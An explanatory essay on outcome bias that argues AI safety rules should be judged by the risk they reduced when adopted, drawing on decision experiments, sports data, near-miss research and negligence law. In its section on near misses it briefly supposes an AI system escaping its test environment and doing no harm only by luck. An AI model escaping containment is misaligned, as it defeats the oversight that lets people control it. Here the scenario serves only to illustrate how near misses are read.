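# Outcome bias and judging AI safety rules by the risk they reduced when adopted

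## What it means to judge a rule by its risk when adopted

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of its result, when the result adds nothing to what the rater already knows about the decision. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) opens with a passage from a 1662 logic textbook, in which Antoine Arnauld observed that people blame someone for bad effects that came about by chance, even when that person acted as wisely as circumstances allowed. The bias matters for AI safety rules, meaning binding requirements on AI developers or users that aim to reduce the chance or size of serious harm. Because the worst of those harms are rare, years can pass without one even if a rule is useless, and one can still occur after a good rule is adopted.

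A rule might halve the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. These percentages are illustrative, but "catastrophe" can be defined fairly precisely. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding one for five years is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, without the rule and 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, with it. The rule therefore lowers the chance of a catastrophe within five years from 9.6% to 4.9%, though the most likely result by far, with or without the rule, is that no catastrophe happens.

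It helps to picture 1,000 runs of the same five years. In about 904 of them no catastrophe comes, rule or no rule. In about 49 a catastrophe comes despite the rule. The rule makes its whole difference in the remaining 47, and in those 47 the public sees just what it sees in the 904: five years in which nothing happened. (This assumes that the rule never causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have occurred.)

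Baseline risk is the risk there would have been over the same period without the rule, here 2% a year or 9.6% over five years. Risk reduction is the baseline risk minus the risk expected with the rule in force, here one percentage point a year or 4.7 points over five years. The baseline can differ from the risk before the rule, because AI systems change quickly. Suppose that without a rule they would have pushed the yearly chance up from 2% to 4%, and that the rule held it at 3%. The risk would have risen after the rule was adopted, but it would still have been one percentage point lower than without the rule. A rule that left the chance at 2% but halved the number of people hurt would also reduce the risk, because risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability.

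Ex ante risk is the probability and size of a harm, judged on the information available at the time of the decision. Judging ex post means judging with knowledge of what happened. The ex ante grade of the example rule depends on the 2%, the 1%, the harm at stake and the rule's cost. A legislature could record that grade on the day it adopts the rule, and nothing in the following five years would change it. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote that "A decision is therefore a bet" and that its quality depends on the stakes and the odds.

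### Sound rules, unsound rules and luck

We call a rule sound if its risk reduction, on the information available at adoption, was worth its cost, and unsound otherwise. We assume that halving the risk in the example was worth the cost. A useless rule, by comparison, would cost money and leave the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 2%. Someone who judges rules only by results will want to keep any rule followed by catastrophe-free years and drop any rule followed by a catastrophe.

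| | Five quiet years | A catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound rule** (yearly chance falls to 1%) | 95.1% likely. The grader keeps the rule, which is right. | 4.9% likely. The grader drops the rule, which is wrong. |
| **Unsound rule** (yearly chance stays at 2%) | 90.4% likely. The grader keeps the rule, which is wrong. | 9.6% likely. The grader drops the rule, which is right. |

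The grader is right in only two of the four cases, those where the outcome happens to match the quality of the rule. Five quiet years follow a useless rule nine times in ten, so the grader usually keeps it. Even a harmful rule that raised the yearly chance to 3% would have an 86% chance of a clean five-year record. A legislature that adopted sound and useless rules in equal numbers and graded each by its result would get about 52% of the grades right, hardly better than tossing a coin.

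A grader can also reach the correct grade for a bad reason. One who praises the sound rule because no catastrophe occurred in the next five years would have praised the useless rule for the same reason. Condemning a sound rule is a rarer mistake than praising a useless one, but it could be very harmful. If a catastrophe strikes in the third year, an angry legislature might repeal the one measure that had been halving the risk.

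### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Hindsight bias, which is closely related to outcome bias, is the tendency to overestimate how likely or foreseeable an event was after learning that it happened. Baron and Hershey distinguish the two by how learning the result affects a rater's grade of the decision. In hindsight bias, the rater changes their estimate of how probable the event was, which can lower the grade. In outcome bias, the rater lowers the grade because of the result itself, without changing that estimate. *Hindsight Evidence*, a *Columbia Law Review* essay on how courts use results, makes the same distinction, defining outcome bias as judging a decision by its outcome regardless of how predictable the outcome was.

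After the catastrophe in the third year of the sound rule, a critic with hindsight bias insists that anyone could have seen it coming and that the risk under the rule must have been 10% or 20% a year. That estimate is wrong, but if it were right, a low grade for the rule would be fair. A critic with outcome bias accepts that the risk was 1% a year and would have been 2% without the rule, but still calls the rule a failure because the catastrophe happened.

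A dated record of the estimates can correct hindsight bias, at least in someone willing to read it, but it doesn't correct outcome bias in a critic who never disputed the figures. Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to isolate the outcome's direct effect on judgment, by fixing the odds in advance and telling people what they were. They point out that outside the laboratory, the two biases can both distort the same judgment, and distort it more than either would alone.

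### Who knew what

Rating a decision by its result is not always a bias, though. It depends on what the rater knows about the decision maker's position, and Baron and Hershey sort the relevant information into three classes:

- **Actor Information**: what only the decision maker knew, at the time of the decision.
- **Judge Information**: what only the person judging knows, at the time of judging.
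- **Joint Information**: what both of them know.

The actor and the judge can be the same person at different times, as when officials look back on their own rule. The result is Judge Information in every case the paper covers.

Suppose that officials approve an AI model after seeing confidential test results, and the model goes on to cause a catastrophe. An outsider who never saw the tests has some reason to suspect that they looked bad. Judging the officials more harshly for that reason is ordinary inference, because the result is evidence about what the officials knew when they decided. Baron and Hershey think that a judge who knows only the result can reasonably start from the hypothesis that a bad outcome came from a bad decision, and they give space-shuttle accidents as an example. They add that results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive others about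 what they knew.

This is why an experimenter cannot demonstrate outcome bias just by showing that people take results into account. Baron and Hershey discuss an earlier study in which nurses read about a colleague's lapse, such as leaving a bed rail down, and judged the colleague more responsible when the patient came to harm. That could be bias, or the nurses could have sensibly guessed from the harm that the patient was drowsy or restless, which the colleague at the bedside might have noticed. To rule out such guesses, the experimenter has to remove Actor Information by giving the judge everything relevant that the actor knew, including the odds. If the judgment still changes with the result, the judge can't be inferring facts that only the actor knew. People may not believe that they have been told everything, but Baron and Hershey count the judgment as biased even then, unless there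 is a good reason for the disbelief.

Results can also legitimately inform the next decision. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with cards. Each card drawn from a deck of unknown composition gives a little information about the proportion of red and black, but drawing from an ordinary deck with replacement teaches nothing because the odds are already known. The example rule is like the ordinary deck, since its 2% and 1% are given. Real AI risk seems much closer to the unknown deck, so a catastrophe under a real rule could justify changing the estimates used in the next decision. It would not make the original decision any worse, because no one could have known the result when making it.

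AI regulation currently involves a good deal of Actor Information. According to KPMG, California exempts from its public records law the incident reports and risk assessments that developers submit to the state. In October 2026, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration had not released the framework behind what amounted to a licensing system for AI models. A citizen who wants to judge decisions based on such undisclosed information has little besides results to go on, so it would be unfair to call relying on those results outcome bias. Officials who want the public to judge them by what they knew when they decided have a reason to publish that information.

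### The rule, the officials and the company

The rules people will be judging vary widely in how much they require. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Illinois has enacted the first state requirement for yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), which begin in 2028. In the US Congress, the proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and a draft SAFE AI Act would let federal officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow (Hashim, Irwin and Ford,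 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Asking whether an AI safety rule worked can mix up three separate judgments. One is about the rule itself. For the Illinois audit, this means estimating how much a yearly audit lowers the chance of a catastrophe, compared with having no audits, using the information available when Governor JB Pritzker signed the act in July 2026. Another is about how the officials reached their decision, including what evidence they looked for and which objections they took seriously. These two judgments can differ, because legislators who read no studies can still pass a sound rule by luck.

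Careful legislators can also adopt a poor rule. Suppose a developer's unpublished tests already showed that audits would miss the main danger. The audit rule would then be a bad bet given everything that anyone knew, but possibly a good bet given everything the officials could have found out. An ex ante grade therefore has to specify whose information it uses. Officials should presumably be judged by what they knew plus what they could have learned with reasonable effort. By that standard, failing to ask is a fault whether or not a disaster follows, although a bad outcome makes the failure much easier to notice, as Baron and Hershey observe about decisions in general.

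*Hindsight Evidence* makes a similar distinction for the courtroom. A party may offer a result to show how likely the harm objectively was beforehand, such as whether a toaster was likely to explode, or to show how well someone made a decision that relied on an estimate of that likelihood. Judging a rule is mostly about how likely the harm was, while judging officials is about how well they decided.

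A company's conduct under the rule should also be judged separately, because a developer can pass every audit and still cause a catastrophe, or evade the audits without causing one. The law can attach consequences to either the conduct or the result. California's statute sets a penalty of up to $1 million for violations, while the SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so liability would depend largely on what the model did.

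Letting results count against a company is easier to defend than letting them count against a rule. Baron and Hershey accept that it generally makes sense to punish people more severely for more severe consequences, because it is usually hard to find out what the actor knew, and the severity of the harm is some clue to how negligent the actor was. They also accept that this practice might set clearer precedents for others, even when the actor's knowledge is known. They treat how severely to punish someone as a separate question from how well that person decided, so they asked people to rate the quality of the thinking and avoided the word "responsible".

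Still, the duties in the state laws depend heavily on foresight. The three statutes that KPMG compares define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will contribute to mass harm. A developer should therefore have included a danger in its risk assessment only if the danger was foreseeable at the time. If the danger has since killed 50 people, those judging the developer will know that, and hindsight bias will make the danger look more foreseeable to them than it was.

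## Experiments on grading decisions by their results

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments with undergraduates to test whether a result can affect how people judge a decision when they already know the odds. Most of the experiments were about medical decisions.

### Surgery with known odds

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the decision from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable"), and were reminded in the instructions to judge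 the quality of the thinking.

Students rated the physician's decision as mildly good when the man lived (0.85 on average) and as a toss-up when he died (−0.05). Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Students rated the successful case higher in 44.3% of pairs and the failed case higher in 9.3%. The other 46.4% were ties, which probably hide some bias, because every student rated both versions and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

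Students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey included cases in which the patient made the decision, since a patient presumably has no private medical knowledge. The bias was still present in these cases, but smaller (0.48 points, against 0.80 for physicians).

The researchers also asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias, and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they hadn't taken the results into account, but all four had rated the successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

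Eight people is very few, so in Experiment 4 Baron and Hershey asked every participant whether results should affect a rating of the decision. They excluded four students who thought that results should count in every rating. The remaining 29 all said that results should not count, but they still rated decisions with good results higher, by 2.90 points on a scale from −30 to 30.

These students also predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, imagining that patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. To remove the obvious reasons for using the result, the instructions said that the physician never performed the operation, had no say in who did, and could not have discovered anything more. Among the 25 students who said that results should not affect this rating either, a good result still raised predicted competence by 3.41 points. The effect is small,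 but it suggests how a regulator that had bad luck with one rule could lose some trust when it proposes the next.

In half of the surgery cases in Experiment 4, one hospital study found a death rate of 12% and another found 4%, with no reason to prefer either. This disagreement did not significantly change the outcome bias, but it lowered the competence ratings whether or not the patient survived. Officials who adopt an AI rule while experts disagree about the danger may also seem less competent.

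### A test that could not help

One set of medical cases, used in Experiments 2 and 4, is closer to a safety rule than the surgery case is. A woman has a 5% chance of a curable cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Out of 1,000 such women, 50 have the cancer and the X-ray flags 40 of them, along with 190 of the 950 who are healthy. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 40 in 230 chance of cancer, or about 17%, which is still below the threshold. Since no result could justify treatment, and the X-ray has costs and dangers, the physician should skip it.

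The 41 students in Experiment 2, by contrast, rated the physician who skipped the X-ray −1.0 on the scale from −30 to 30 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she turned out to have cancer. They rated a physician who ordered the X-ray and got a negative result 16.8 if she was healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. Her health affected the ratings of both physicians, but ordering the useless test affected the ratings more. In Experiment 4, the students rated the physician who skipped the X-ray about equally low whether she was healthy or had cancer (−10.5 and −11.0), and still strongly preferred the physician who ordered it.

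A rule would be a lot like that X-ray if it required developers to run an evaluation whose result could never change the decision to release a model. These ratings suggest that people could rate such a rule highly even after a disaster, just because someone had visibly taken a precaution. If so, grading by results is only one way people misjudge safety rules, and it may not cause the largest errors.

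### Gambles and card decks

Students may have suspected that the 8% figure left out something relevant, since medical decisions are rarely as simple as a vignette. For Experiment 3, Baron and Hershey switched to gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the stated odds and payoffs are all there is to know. Forty students rated 16 of them. In one, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision to gamble averaged 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Over all four pairs of this kind, winning raised the rating by 9.91 points, about twice the effect of a successful operation on the same scale in Experiment 2.

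The result of the option not taken also affected students' ratings. In some cases the man took the certain $200 and then learned how the gamble would have turned out. Students rated his choice 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won, although he had the same $200 either way. The average effect over the four pairs of this kind was 5.03 points. Voters could likewise think less of a state's AI rule because a neighbouring state without one came to no harm. But the odds of harm from AI are unknown, unlike the odds on a roulette wheel, so the neighbour's experience would also be some evidence about the risk.

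In all these experiments each student saw both the good and the bad version, which may have led them to think the result was supposed to matter. Experiment 5 avoided this by showing each student only one version. The subjects were 111 students in Baron's own course on thinking and decision making. They imagined that another student chose a deck of cards for both of them, and that each of them would win $20 if the card drawn was red and nothing if it was black. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix of red and black. The other student chose twice, using each deck once, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after learning the results, subjects stated how much they would pay, or would need to receive, to let that student make two more choices for them.

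Of the 56 who saw wins, 18 became more willing to hand over the choice and one became less willing. Of the 55 who saw losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. The other 67 didn't change their answers.

For about half of the class, the other student started with the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. The winner had drawn a red card from the mystery deck, which suggests that it contains a lot of red cards, so the winner should have stayed with it. The loser had drawn a black card and was right to switch. Although the loser made the better decisions, 13 of 29 subjects became more willing to trust the winner and only three of 29 became more willing to trust the loser. Among all the students who showed the bias, only one cited the result as a reason.

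### Do people think results should count?

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses and gave each person only one version of the case. Participants had to correctly answer questions about the death rate and the result before rating the decision.

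On the same scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, and conventionally call 0.8 large. In this experiment, *d* was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. In the original experiment, it was 0.53 and 0.21 respectively, though the change of design makes the two sets of figures hard to compare. Aiyer and colleagues note that their comprehension questions may have enlarged the effect by drawing attention to the result.

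Surprisingly, people tended to say that they should take the outcome into account. The four groups' average answers were between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), and only 44 people answered 1 or 2. (The paper's discussion describes these 44 as the ones who thought outcomes important, which is the opposite of what its results show.) The 44 still rated success above failure, 1.71 to 0.96, but the size of that gap is very uncertain with so few people (95% interval for *d*, 0.21 to 1.08).

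The bias replicated well, but the participants in 2023 did not generally share the Pennsylvania students' view that results should not count. Their answers may overstate the disagreement, because they gave them after rating the decision and may have been defending their ratings. Some may also have taken "the outcome" to mean the possible outcomes, which anyone should consider. Even so, their average answer was far from the students' view.

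The students in the 1988 study agreed that a decision should be judged by what was known when it was made. They broke that standard, and many of them found it instructive to learn that they had. If most people are like the 2023 sample, they don't accept the standard, and anyone who wants the public to grade safety rules by the risk known at adoption will first have to persuade them to accept it.

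*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, reports similar ratings in a much larger sample. Ratings of the physician's decision in the bypass case averaged 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, and 1.64 and 1.04 in a later wave of the survey. The questionnaire lists death rates of 8% and 2%, apparently with the lower rate for the failed operation. If so, people gave the lower rating to the decision with the better odds, and the outcome bias is larger than the gap in ratings suggests.

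### Why the result sways people

Baron and Hershey offer three explanations for outcome bias but tested only one, that a result draws attention to the arguments it supports. When a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death stands out as an argument against operating, even when the rater tries to reconsider the case from scratch. In Experiments 2 and 3, students rated how much each argument for or against the decision mattered. After a good result, they gave more weight to the arguments for a physician's decision to operate and for a gamble that someone had taken. Their ratings did not shift in this way for patients' decisions, for the X-ray or for gambles not taken. Outcome bias still appeared in all of those cases, so attention can explain only part of it.

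Another explanation is that people overextend a rule of thumb. They are used to inferring a bad decision from a bad result, and may keep doing so even when they have all the relevant information. This seems the most plausible of the three explanations, but the evidence for it is remarks students made when justifying their answers, and none of the five experiments tested it directly.

The last explanation is that people treat luck as a personal trait. One student wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Baron and Hershey say they did not test this idea directly.

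Aiyer and colleagues looked at three other possible links between the result and the rating. People's views on how important outcomes are and how responsible the decision maker was explained none of the effect. The belief that most people would have made the same choice accounted for about 15% of it. That analysis was exploratory and can't show whether people thought less of the choice because it seemed unusual, or found it unusual because they already thought less of it.

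Enjoying effortful thought may not do much to reduce outcome bias. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, which covers 409 people, those who scored higher on a measure of this trait, called "need for cognition", were not significantly less biased. Drawing attention to the decision makers' intentions before asking for a rating looks more promising. Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 in which Sezer and others reduced the bias this way.

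### Professionals and policies

Professionals show the bias too. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 doctors who supervise general practice trainees each scored diagnostic decisions by trainees in six cases. The versions of a case differed only in a final sentence about how the patient fared. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 or below means insufficient, the average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The supervisors also wrote more criticism after bad outcomes. Some of this could be hindsight bias, if the right diagnosis looked more obvious to supervisors who knew how the case had ended. Dolan (2024) reported similar findings for experienced pilots who judged decisions in simulated flights, in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*.

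All of these people were judging someone else's decisions. The best evidence on people judging their own, with money and careers at stake, comes from basketball. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) examined when professional coaches change their strategy in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*. *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of these economists, describes data from over 20,000 National Basketball Association (NBA) games. Teams that win by one point and teams that lose by one point have nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after, so a coach learns almost nothing from whether the team narrowly won or lost. Coaches nonetheless changed their starting line-up more often after a narrow loss than after a narrow win.

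Published accounts differ on how much more often teams change their line-up after a narrow loss than after a narrow win. Behavioral Scientist reports an increase of 17%. BYU's *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, a news release from the economists' university, reports changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, which is a larger increase. It also reports that these hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

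The economists also checked whether coaches react to luck, using opponents' free-throw accuracy, which a coach has almost no influence over. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was still about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. Betting odds, which reflect most of what is predictable about a game, had almost no correlation with free-throw luck.

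*Replication* (2023), a paper in the *Journal of Economic Psychology*, confirms the NBA result and extends it to women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though in some instances the bias has weakened over time. However, a coach who knows that a loss was bad luck might still change the line-up to show an impatient owner that something is being done, in which case the outcome bias would be the owner's. A regulator who rewrites a sound rule after a disaster could likewise be responding to outcome bias in the legislature.

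Researchers have studied outcome bias less in public policy. In an experiment published in 2022, roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats rated policy decisions about the COVID-19 pandemic. When a policy helped either health or the economy without harming the other, only the result affected the ratings, and successful decisions were rated much higher. Party also mattered when a policy helped one at the expense of the other, as business closures did. In those cases, Republicans favoured Republican decision makers, Democrats favoured decisions that put health first, and both groups still showed outcome bias. AI safety rules usually trade safety against cost, so people may well grade them by both results and party.

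The nearest thing to an AI study is *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), in which one person delegated a risky investment decision to another, who could make it alone or leave it to an algorithm. The first person then rewarded or penalised the second, sometimes knowing how the investment had turned out. Results strongly affected the assessment, whether the second person or the algorithm had made the decision.

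If officials expect to be judged by results, that could change which rules they adopt. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, planned an experiment on whether bosses who award bonuses by results push people into choosing the worse of two lotteries. Suppose both lotteries depend on the same roll of a die. The better one pays the number rolled in dollars, plus 50 cents. The worse one pays the number plus a dollar on any roll from one to five, but only $1 on a six. Its prizes run from $1 to $6, against $1.50 to $6.50 for the better lottery, but it pays more on five rolls out of six. Someone whose boss compares the two payouts after the roll, and rewards whoever picked the higher one, should pick the worse lottery. Going without a safety rule can be a similar bet, since it saves money in most years but loses far more in a year with a disaster.

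### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, by luck or a last safeguard, did not. Some years without a catastrophe may have come very close to one. A near miss is evidence of danger, so it ought to make people more careful.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers often count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate, so a manager could know the correct failure rate and still take it less seriously after a near miss. In one experiment, they gave all participants data on failures but only some a paragraph about near misses, so comparing the two groups shows how the near misses affect a choice.

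Tinsley and Dillon later found, with Matthew Cronin, that the effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. People who see near misses as "disasters that did not occur" underestimate later dangers and make riskier decisions, according to the abstract Schneier (2015) reproduces in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

This is outcome bias on a smaller scale, because people focus on the harmless ending and overlook what the event revealed about the odds. Suppose an AI system escapes its test environment and does no damage only because a server happens to be down. One reader of the incident report could conclude that the safeguards are weak, and another that such escapes are harmless. California's requirement to report serious incidents would give the state the facts, but whether officials became more cautious would depend on which conclusion they drew.

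### From bypass operations to AI rules

The effects are real but mostly modest. The studies used different scales, so the last column gives each gap as a share of its scale's full range.

| Study | Raters | Gap between good and bad results | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, Experiment 1 | 20 students | 0.70 (−3 to 3) | 12% |
| Baron and Hershey, Experiment 2 | 41 students | 3.50 to 4.97 (−30 to 30) | 6–8% |
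| Baron and Hershey, Experiment 3, gambles taken | 40 students | 9.91 (−30 to 30) | 17% |
| Baron and Hershey, Experiment 4 | 29 students | 2.90 (−30 to 30) | 5% |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 692 people online | 1.10 (−3 to 3) | 18% |
| *Twin-2K-500*, first wave | over 2,000 people | 0.78 (−3 to 3) | 13% |
| *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical* *Reasoning?* | 62 supervising doctors | 1.01 (1 to 10) | 11% |

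A shift of 5% to 18% will rarely turn strong approval into condemnation. In the replication, the average rater still thought the decision to operate was correct after the patient had died. A shift of that size matters most when opinion is already divided. Baron and Hershey designed the bypass case to divide opinion, choosing an 8% death rate because earlier trials suggested it would make the decision look difficult. Many AI rules are at least as contested, so a moderate bias could determine whether one is kept. The effect might be smaller for a rule that nearly everyone thinks is worthwhile.

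Aiyer and colleagues note that neither they nor Baron and Hershey had a group who rated the bypass decision without learning the result. So it is unclear how much of the gap comes from success raising the rating and how much from failure lowering it. These would be different problems for safety rules. The first would lead people to credit useless rules for years without a disaster, and the second would lead them to blame sound rules when a disaster happens.

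People may also judge a safety rule after years without a catastrophe differently from how they judge a successful surgery. A patient who survives a bypass is a visible success, but nobody sees a catastrophe that a rule prevented, so people may not think about the rule at all. The experiments also involve much smaller harms, with one patient facing an 8% risk or a few hundred dollars at stake, while AI safety rules are meant to prevent catastrophes whose probability nobody can state with confidence.

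When the odds are not stated, hindsight bias can add to the error. But some of the fall in a rule's rating after a disaster would be justified, because the disaster is also evidence about the risk.

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which people grade an AI safety rule, or any safety rule with a stated risk reduction, after learning what happened next. Studies of mock jurors and of public reactions to averted disasters mostly concern liability and credit. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Participants would read that a rule cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% at a given cost. One group would then learn that five years passed without a catastrophe, another that a catastrophe came in the third year, and a third group would learn nothing about the result. Repeating the test with a rule that leaves the chance at 2% would show whether people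 notice the risk reduction.

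## The case for judging a rule by the risk known at adoption

Decision analysts, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, tend to think it obvious that a decision should be judged by what was known when it was made. Ward Edwards, who held that a decision is a bet, called it "a very familiar elementary point" that the outcome should not affect how the decision is graded. Baron and Hershey quote him alongside a 1974 book for managers by Brown, Kahr and Peterson, which makes the milder claim that "decision makers cannot infallibly be graded by their results". Under that claim, results can still be an imperfect clue to how good a decision was, which Edwards's view rules out, at least once the stakes and odds are known.

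A legislature voting on an AI safety rule can only choose between levels of risk, such as a 2% or a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. It can base that choice on the evidence that exists on the day of the vote, plus whatever it could have gathered by then. Calling the choice unsound means claiming that this evidence pointed to a better option. A catastrophe three years later was not part of the evidence, so it can't show that the legislature should have chosen differently.

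Suppose two states adopt the same rule on the same evidence, and each then faces its own 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe. Five years later, one of them has had a catastrophe. Anyone who judges decisions by their results has to say that one legislature chose well and the other badly, although they made the same choice for the same reasons. Baron and Hershey suggest a similar check, asking what advice we could have given beforehand. Knowing about the catastrophe adds only the advice to foresee it, which nobody could have followed.

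Adopting a safety rule isn't a bad decision just because the rule turns out to prevent no harm. One objection is that safety rules exist to prevent harm, so the grade should depend on whether the rule prevented any. Defenders of the ex ante standard can agree that this is worth knowing, and that a legislature should reconsider a rule when it learns something new. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, lists the ability to change course on new information as one mark of a good decision. But whether to keep or repeal the rule is a separate decision from whether to adopt it, with its own stakes and odds.

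The same guide lists practicality as a mark of a good decision, including whether political leaders and the public will accept it. So if legislators can foresee that an angry public will force them to repeal a rule after the first catastrophe, their estimate of the risk it reduces should cover only the years they expect it to last.

### The Hand formula

American courts use a similar standard to decide whether someone was careless. The best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals case in the Second Circuit about a barge called the *Anna C*. In January 1944 she was moored at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines badly, all six barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in her hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak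 because her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours before she broke loose.

The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand applied this test without numbers, by considering what the owner could have expected in a busy wartime harbour with short January days, where tugs were constantly moving barges in and out. He found that careless work by a hurried crew was "not beyond reasonable expectation", so the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

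Suppose an AI developer could lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. This precaution removes only half of the risk, so its cost should be compared with the expected loss it prevents, which is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million a year. Under the formula, skipping the precaution is negligent if it costs $6 million a year and reasonable if it costs $15 million, whether or not the accident happens.

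Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, explain that a judge or jury must apply the formula to what the defendant should have known at the time, regardless of what anyone learned later, though whether juries can do this is a separate question. They also note that a plaintiff has to prove damage. A developer that skips the $6 million precaution has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without the accident, and in that case no court will examine its decision. Negligence law therefore applies an ex ante standard only after harm has occurred. A legislature reviewing its own rules could also apply that standard to decisions that led to no harm.

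British workplace law requires a more cautious comparison. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may skip a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk. The judgment also requires the employer to make this comparison "at a point of time anterior to the accident" (quoted in Bampton, 2025).

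Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) interprets this test as a bias towards safety that should grow with the risk, but it gives no figure for how much disproportion is "gross". If the limit were three to one, the developer in the example would have to spend up to $30 million a year to remove $10 million of expected harm, so the $15 million precaution would become compulsory. HSE also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, reasoning that society minds one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each. People who want AI rules to err heavily on the side of safety can therefore accept the ex ante standard, because it determines which information counts and leaves open how cautious to be.

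However, HSE's convention is to measure a precaution's benefit against the present situation rather than the baseline risk. This would work badly for AI because a rule that only slowed a rising risk would seem to have made things worse.

American courts sometimes judge rules by the analysis behind them. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, mentions a 2011 case in which a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have let some shareholders nominate company directors. The court found the agency's analysis of costs and benefits inadequate. Coffee calls the decision controversial and sees it as a win for a well-organised business lobby. Well-funded opponents could likewise use the ex ante standard to attack the written analysis behind a sound AI rule before the rule has had any results.

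### How grading by results could distort officials' choices

Grades also matter because officials respond to them. Suppose an official with two years left in office inherits the rule that cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, after five years without a catastrophe. The rule costs $6 million a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1 billion. Repealing the rule would save $12 million over the two years, but it would raise the chance of a catastrophe in that time from 2.0% to 4.0%. That would add nearly $20 million in expected losses, so the official should keep the rule.

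If voters judge officials by results, however, an official who repeals the rule can take credit for the saving and has a 96% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Repeal would harm the official's career on balance only if a catastrophe in office hurt it about 50 times as much as the saving helped. Officials can lose their jobs only once, so the penalty may not be that large for many of them.

Suppose the official keeps the rule and a catastrophe happens anyway, without giving experts any reason to change their 1% estimate. Someone then proposes a second rule that would cost $50 million a year and lower the yearly chance from 1% to 0.9%. That reduction is worth $1 million a year, so the second rule costs 50 times its expected benefit. The chance of two years without another catastrophe is 98.2% with the second rule and 98.0% without it, so adopting it makes almost no difference to the result.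 But voters may credit the second rule if no catastrophe follows, and another catastrophe would be much worse for an official who had done nothing after the first. The students' preference for the physician who ordered the useless X-ray suggests that adopting the rule could also be popular in itself.

If voters graded by the stakes and odds instead, the same official would do best to keep the first rule and reject the second.

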